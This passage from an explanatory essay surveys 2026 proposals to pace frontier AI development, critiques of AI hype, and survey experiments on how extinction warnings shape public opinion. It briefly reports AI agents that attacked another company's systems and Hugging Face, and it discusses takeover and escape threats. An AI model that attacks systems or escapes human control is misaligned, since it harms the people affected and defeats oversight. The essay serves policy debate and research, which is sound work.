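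The entente would use its lead for diplomacy. Amodei worried about AI's risks in 2024 as well, but his strategy gave the entente reasons to hurry and no point at which to slow down. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found much the same outlook in his June 2026 essay, where he still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies behind export controls.

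In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), the paper that warned of "global Russian roulette", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would try to stop it. They thought a country close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, by bombing its data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believed it already described the great powers' position. They wanted governments to make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and putting data centers far from cities. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to compete with China in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home.

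Under this plan, a large lead would provoke rivals to wreck the leader's computers. The leader slows down to avoid this, so nobody has to rely on its goodwill. But the rivals need to know how far along the leader is, and much of the progress in AI comes from algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. A government that fears it will notice too late has a reason to attack early. Sabotage also works only until the leader's AI can defend against it, so deterrence, too, is possible only for a limited time.

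### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of misbehaving agents had attacked another company's systems, and these two things persuaded Amodei that careful building was no longer enough. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he proposed three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
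2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and considered them the key to the rest of the plan, since companies have little reason to trust a competitor's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

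*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if democracies slowed more, those projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they survived those risks, dominate democracies militarily.

He also believes that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. A lead of three to nine months is too short for that unless China also slows down or American laboratories would otherwise be pulling further ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing could provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies could keep their positions relative to one another if they all slowed down equally, but the United States would lose some of its lead if they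 progressed more slowly than China.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which appeared in November, Amodei named five principles for a law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers of each new frontier model when they start to train it or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that is too dangerous.
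- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes compulsory.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it can help build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Progress has to leave time for safety work to keep up. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

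He still rejected a full pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they can't, but didn't say what evidence would change its mind.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making developers stop only when they fail to show that a model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while under heavy pressure to approve.

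### How the industry responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

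The agreement followed earlier public support for being able to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Stephanie Chan, who also signed, said Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

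*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in early September Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that others are racing to buy, was openly invoking the arrival of AGI. His remarks seem to support Amodei's sense of urgency, but Amodei's plan depends on export controls, which Nvidia has called misguided.

The company leaders had endorsed pacing AI development without agreeing on how fast it should go. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds pacing more attractive than a pause because governments could speed AI up or slow it down depending on how well their institutions were coping. But he complains that "no one knows what that means". Companies can all support pacing while each expects the others to do most of it.

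### Pausing first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants the steps in a different order. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

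The deal they have in mind is the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal, called Plan A, as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep improving AI, but gradually. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, call the extra time a "cautious decade" for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

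In *AI 2040* the international deal comes before serious regulation at home. A month later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that starting at home might be better. The paper argues that the US government could impose a temporary pause with little preparation by making companies use all their computing power to serve users. Later the government could require, for example, 70% for users and 25% for safety work that the companies publish, leaving 5% for everything else. It could also bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

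Their eventual ideal is for independent assessors to enforce a ceiling on risk. They suggest, for example, that a company's activities should carry less than a 1% existential risk per month. At that limit, a single company could create a risk of about 11% over a year, so a cautious government would have to set the ceiling far lower.

The group has also estimated how much time various measures would gain. The figures come from its own models and are very uncertain, and the group wants a long slowdown, but they at least allow a comparison:

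| Measure | What it would delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from Amodei's principles | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
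| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from Amodei's principles | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on the computing power used to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | The rapid improvement that follows once AI builds better AI | About a year |
| The deal in *AI 2040* | Superintelligence | 10 years, by assumption |

If these estimates are roughly right, the waiting period would provide about a sixth of the extra year that Amodei considers valuable. His other principles might add more, depending on how strictly the government applied them. The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean think that even a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

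Amodei and Lifland disagree much more about safety than about the lead. Amodei treats the lead as a limit in his essays but does not say how long it is. Lifland writes that it is "nowhere near" the many years that a safe slowdown would take. Amodei says that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks it would take many years to make them very small, and doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent AI.

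Some of this disagreement may be about the target, since cutting a risk from 20% to 5% would greatly reduce it without making it very small. But most of their disagreement over the order of the steps comes from how the time each thinks safety needs compares with the lead over China. Amodei's year or two is three to 21 months longer than a lead of three to nine months. Tighter chip controls and America's extra computing power could conceivably make up that difference, so he can leave the agreement with China until last. Lifland's ten years is more than nine years longer than the lead, and the United States could not make up that difference alone. If Lifland is right about how much time safety needs, an agreement with China has to come early.

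Pausing first also has a serious problem, because the American lead would shrink during the talks. If China continued at half its usual pace, six months of talks would cut a six-month lead to three months. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate. China would have an incentive to stall, and if the talks failed, American companies would be less able to go slowly when they resumed. The AI Futures Project can reply that an American pause deprives Chinese companies of models to copy and algorithms to steal, and that a partial deal might come sooner. Still, anyone who proposes to pause first should say how long companies would wait for a deal before resuming.

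### Whether anyone would spend a lead

Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause", because China won't. He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". On that view, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down, because each month of delay makes a Chinese win a little more likely and the safety gained counts for nothing. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but his plan works only if the government also thinks that losing control of AI matters about as much as losing to China.

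Companies have their own reasons to keep a lead. Karpf points out that while Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Amodei says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is only sometimes true. He also argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence. A rule that binds every American company would help, because no company would fall behind the others by obeying it.

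A lead also gets harder to give up as it becomes more valuable. In the toy model of runaway improvement, a three-month lead meant little a year before the end and a great deal in the last week. A government that saved its lead until then would have to give up what might look like permanent dominance, just when AI was improving fastest and was hardest to control. Using the lead earlier would be politically easier, but researchers would have weaker systems to study. None of the plans resolves this dilemma, but a law that fixed in advance when companies must slow down would at least take the decision away from people in the middle of a race.

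Whether rival governments would agree to slow down depends largely on how their leaders rate the possible outcomes. Suppose each government gives 10 points to an outcome in which both are careful, 7 to racing alone and winning, 4 to an outcome in which both race, and 0 to being careful alone. Each then does best by being careful if it expects the other to be careful, and by racing if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If winning alone is worth 12 points instead, each government does best by racing whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind. Evidence that a winner would probably lose control of its AI lowers the value of winning alone. By producing such evidence, safety research can make a slowdown easier to agree on even before it makes AI safer.

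In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls for governments to "build the brakes" before they know whether they will need them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He argues that some opponents of restraint admit that humanity's survival might depend on it, and that their plan in that case amounts to dying. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or unwisely give authoritarian governments an advantage. Building the ability to stop doesn't use up any of the lead over China, so a government could start now even if it hasn't decided whether to use that lead to slow down.

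### Export controls alongside a deal

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His second essay backs three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz, who also supports them. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the plan would benefit China, though a slowdown with tighter chip controls seems unlikely to do so.

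Export controls and cooperation can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and still signed treaties with it on nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while keeping its controls on chips. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up power. The nuclear treaties accepted a rough balance between the two sides, whereas Amodei wants to keep China behind.

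Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This pressure works only if agreeing to a deal would ease it. China gains little from accepting inspections if the United States intends to keep its chip controls regardless. Offering to loosen the controls in return would give up some of the American lead, but the lead was meant to be used to secure such a deal.

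The United States would have to be careful about how much it gave up. Carlsmith notes that algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, and that each chip inspectors miss becomes more useful as algorithms improve. The United States would therefore want China to have few chips. China would have more reason for the same worry, because the United States would have several times its computing power.

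China may also doubt that the United States believes its own warnings. In a comment on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a reader imagines Chinese negotiators asking why America wants cooperation while it goes on developing AI unchecked, and concluding that it only wants an advantage. The reader wants the United States to start with a national commission that can ban dangerous training runs. As a signal, the commission would demand less of the United States than the pause Lifland wants, and it could stay in place if the talks failed. Aschenbrenner's plan would send the opposite signal, since he would make his offer only once the United States was sure to win. The lead that was meant to give Americans time could also push China to act quickly. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before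 such an advantage became lasting.

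## Whether both sides share and profit from one premise

Most people who argue about whether to race or slow down assume that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide the fate of nations. Some critics consider this assumption a sales pitch and think that people who warn about AI help spread it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this habit "criti-hype". Critics who do this accept a seller's inflated claims but call the technology terrible instead of wonderful. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his idea as criticism "which both needs and feeds on hype".

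Software that is supposed to read people's emotions is an example. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers promise, argues that such warnings support the makers' claim that the software works. The warnings could also speed up its use in places the new rules don't cover. If a law banned it only on the street, for example, an employer might conclude that it was worth buying.

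Journalists can gain from criti-hype too. In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the hosts interviewed Vinsel and admitted that writers at their own site were often fond of it.

"Hype" means an inflated claim, so anyone who calls a warning criti-hype is assuming that the technology can't do what the warning says. Researchers can test that assumption for emotion-reading software, but it is much harder to test for AI that nobody has built yet. Using the label doesn't show that the assumption is true.

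### The replies to the pause letter

The signers of the 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. Its title refers to the idea that such models string words together by probability, without understanding them. Four of the people who wrote the paper, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, they blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted rules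 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Bender accused the letter's writers of "helping those building this stuff sell it", according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). According to KQED, her later book with Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, presents AI boosters and doomers as two groups that feed the same hype. Mitchell said the letter's narrative benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation, as Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported. Her suspicion looked more plausible four months later, when Musk announced his own AI company. But thousands of other people signed the letter, and most of them had no AI company to promote.

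Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also called the letter criti-hype. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they answered each of the letter's fears with an existing problem. The signers feared a flood of machine-made propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about careless use. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. The signers also feared that AI would make all workers obsolete, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that companies were already training AI on artists' work without paying for it. The signers' last fear was a loss of control over civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor warned of hackers who could trick an AI assistant into leaking its user's data.

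They thought companies gained from the letter in two ways. It repeated OpenAI's claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", which made the products sound extraordinary. Fear of misuse also gave companies an excuse to keep their models secret, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that countries compete to control a machine they believe to be all-powerful, and that this competition brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. American policy since 2023 fits this account fairly well. But American companies and officials were already warning about China in 2017, so the pause letter can't have started the race.

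Narayanan and Kapoor's own expectations have proved only partly right. They were right to worry about the security of AI that acts on a user's behalf. They also argued that containing AI was hopeless because a model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a laptop. Small models have spread widely, but developers still need huge data centers to train the most capable models, and governments can find those data centers.

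### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and think people can stay in control without drastic policies.

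They expect this because a new capability must pass through several stages before it changes an economy, and each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. The invention is the language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then use it to make simple apps. In the last stage, people change how they work and live, perhaps with software made to order for each of them.

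Turning a model into a dependable product can be slow. Prospect reports that hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and that unusual situations on the road have delayed self-driving cars by years. Adoption can also be slow. According to O'Reilly, about a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used one on a given day. But a company can sometimes quickly close such a gap between what AI can do and how people use it, for instance by choosing the right model for the user.

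If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both camps are exaggerating the urgency. Slow adoption would give lawmakers more time before mass unemployment, and a month's delay in AI would cause fewer deaths if hospitals were already struggling to keep up with new discoveries. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty about AI, which amounts to more deliberation.

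Narayanan and Kapoor's account is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on adoption. A hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, and an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory could do harm before hospitals have rewritten their procedures to use AI. Pause advocates worry mostly about the second danger, so they can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and still fear what happens inside OpenAI.

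*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the fair logical objection that change can be slow and still unprecedented. The essay then argues that because AI isn't normal, it is critical for the United States and its allies to keep control of its direction. So people who reject the word "normal" may call for a race as easily as for a pause.

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after their essay on AI as normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, the scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. A government therefore can't simply choose a policy halfway between the two.

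In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework but said it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. He thus shares more of the premise than the word "normal" suggests.

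Vinsel now holds a similar view. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), he calls AI adoption normal and even boring, but says historians now know the tools are useful for research. He thinks hype leads people to try a technology, but that they keep using it only if it helps them. If so, criti-hype's frightening warnings might persuade someone to try a chatbot, but they won't make her keep paying for a bad one. Such warnings could have more influence on investors and defence ministries, who spend money on what they expect AI to become.

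### Three stories about a turning point

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, identify a different shared premise. They compared three texts: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of DAIR, which published the reply to the pause letter. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much control people have over the outcome.

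Oldenburg and Papyshev found what they call "critical juncture logic" in the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people take one kind of radical action. MIRI expects extinction without a global "off switch", Andreessen expects stagnation unless regulators stay out of the way of free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities that technology has harmed take power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories narrow the choices a government considers. They would rather see rules that officials adjust as they watch what AI does in practice.

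The comparison applies the charge of exaggeration to some of the people who made it. But it rests on one text from each group, and people write manifestos to demand radical action. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that they didn't study how these ideas reach policymakers. Their word "deterministic" seems too strong, since a doctor can say that an infection will kill an untreated patient without being a fatalist. The texts also differ on timing. MIRI describes a narrow window, but none of the passages quoted from DAIR, which cover matters such as paying research participants, sets a deadline.

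### Two charges from September 2026

When Amodei called for a slower pace and Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium, some Chinese commentators saw little difference between them. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quotes several. Li Yong, a trade researcher, said both camps see AI as the key to continued American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." China's Foreign Ministry called the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering".

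This reading fits Amodei quite well, since he wants to slow down and to tighten controls on chips for China. It doesn't fit Sanders, Yudkowsky or Lifland, who would stop American laboratories and accept a smaller lead. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models that same month. These commentators also have an interest, because Chinese companies would gain from looser chip controls. Readers should check their claims for that reason, as they should Amodei's.

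Karpf, the critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But he complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. He observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Much of Karpf's argument is about the evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned a fifth of that would soon apply to work there. If the industry's funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

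In November Amodei proposed requiring the evaluators by law, which answers the first objection but not the one about pay. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. If she is right, a government that feels short of time could start by enforcing existing laws.

### The statement against Anthropic

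On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

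The signers included Nate Soares, three leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the futurist ideas popular in Silicon Valley. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety: "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

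The signers could agree because the charge is inconsistency. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy can still object to a company that warns of it while racing to build it. The organisers' introduction says that Anthropic and its rivals are racing to build superintelligence, but the signers endorsed only the paragraph below it. The coalition's breadth is therefore poor evidence that its members share a premise about what AI will do. Some of them also compete with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models people can use instead of Claude.

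Most relevantly, the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is close to what Vinsel's idea predicts, since the same capability serves as both a danger and an asset. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. These figures don't show whether the warnings raised the price, because investors could also see how capable the company's models were.

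Warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, and Sanders has used their own statements to argue for a ban. An executive who only wanted to advertise could do so in a safer way.

### What the premise gets right

A speaker's interest affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a danger is 50% likely to be real. A company that profits from sounding powerful might issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 57%, so it is weak evidence that the danger is real, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. If someone with nothing to sell would issue the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, the estimate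 should rise to 80%.

Many pause advocates have no AI to sell. They may gain donations, readers or votes, but their critics can gain readers too. A person can also believe what a weapon's makers say about its power and still want to restrain them. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, gave the example of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who in 1950 publicly discussed a cobalt bomb that might make the Earth uninhabitable. Szilárd wanted people to see where the technology could lead, and wasn't proposing that anyone build the bomb.

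The premise has held up best on what AI can do. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor had good reason to doubt that exam scores showed AI to be "human-competitive". Since then, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Narayanan himself says that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. It is a mistake to still dismiss such abilities as hype. But AI may be slower to earn trust in medicine and law, because no program can check a diagnosis or a legal strategy as completely as a computer can check a formal proof.

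People still disagree about how quickly those abilities will change the economy. Anthropic's valuation shows that investors expect a great deal, but it doesn't measure what AI has done so far. Vinsel and Narayanan could be right about most workplaces even if AI has already transformed software companies.

The fear of losing control of AI now has some evidence behind it. In 2023 the Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter could describe "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were real, whether or not they had minds. But they did limited damage, and people regained control. An AI that nobody can ever stop would be far more capable, and experts still disagree about whether AI will reach that point.

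The idea of a single finish line has the least evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks that if trends continue, we might have AI able to overthrow governments within a year, but adds, "We also might not." Narayanan expects no such moment. Without one, it is much harder to argue that a country that falls behind can never catch up, or that the world has only one chance to stop.

The case for restraint doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, however. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport rejects the idea altogether but still objects to the eccentric way a few companies are pursuing it. He thinks AI could keep improving with much less collateral damage if they changed their approach. A government could act on that view without believing anyone's deadline.

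## What experiments show about fear and race messages

Critics of the pause letter complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

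Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so they would all sound alike. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

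The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
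| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would pass by luck alone.

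Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the significance threshold, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third result's unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall that big is unlikely. People can apparently worry about present and long-term harms at once, and in the third experiment they rated present harms as more likely regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more cautious claim than the paper's title does, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

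Extinction warnings could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results don't show how the warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. A person can take on a second worry fairly easily, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to drop one to add another.

### What longer warnings do

Five headlines are not much to read. In another experiment, in May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words before asking for their views on AI. Of the participants, 829 read an article about AI's benefits, 877 read one about its risks, and 1,330 in a control group read only a definition of AI.

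On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, and the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no detectable effect on it. Very short messages had less effect in an earlier experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read one sentence about social progress, 55% among those who read one sentence about a "Pandora's box", and 58% among those who read neither.

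The researchers in 2024 also asked people whether scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications. Agreement rose by 0.31 points among those who had read about risks and didn't change among those who had read about benefits. This is one of the few results that bear on deliberation, and it suggests that a frightening article can make people more supportive of waiting. But the article covered topics such as jobs, surveillance and schooling, and didn't focus on a deadline. The result also doesn't show whether the readers themselves thought for longer.

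The comparison with the control group is flawed. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so no one was removed from it for skimming and its members were probably less patient on average. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning with an explicit deadline. The researchers mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change anyone's mind at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three articles on AI catastrophe. One passage compares AI to nuclear weapons and calls for immediate measures "with the clock ticking".

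After reading these excerpts, the 97 people who passed a comprehension test saw AI's effect on society as less positive. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. This measures the strength of the evidence for a change, and is a poor guide to its size. Readers also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37, which would be a problem for anyone who uses such warnings to argue for compulsory testing. However, readers answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of the drop. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, which the warnings were largely about.

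*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presenting the case that AI could cause human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches at Harvard, before taking questions.

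The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't move. The average change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
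| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This evidence is weak because the poll had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the answers. The 20% figure for experts represents two people. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

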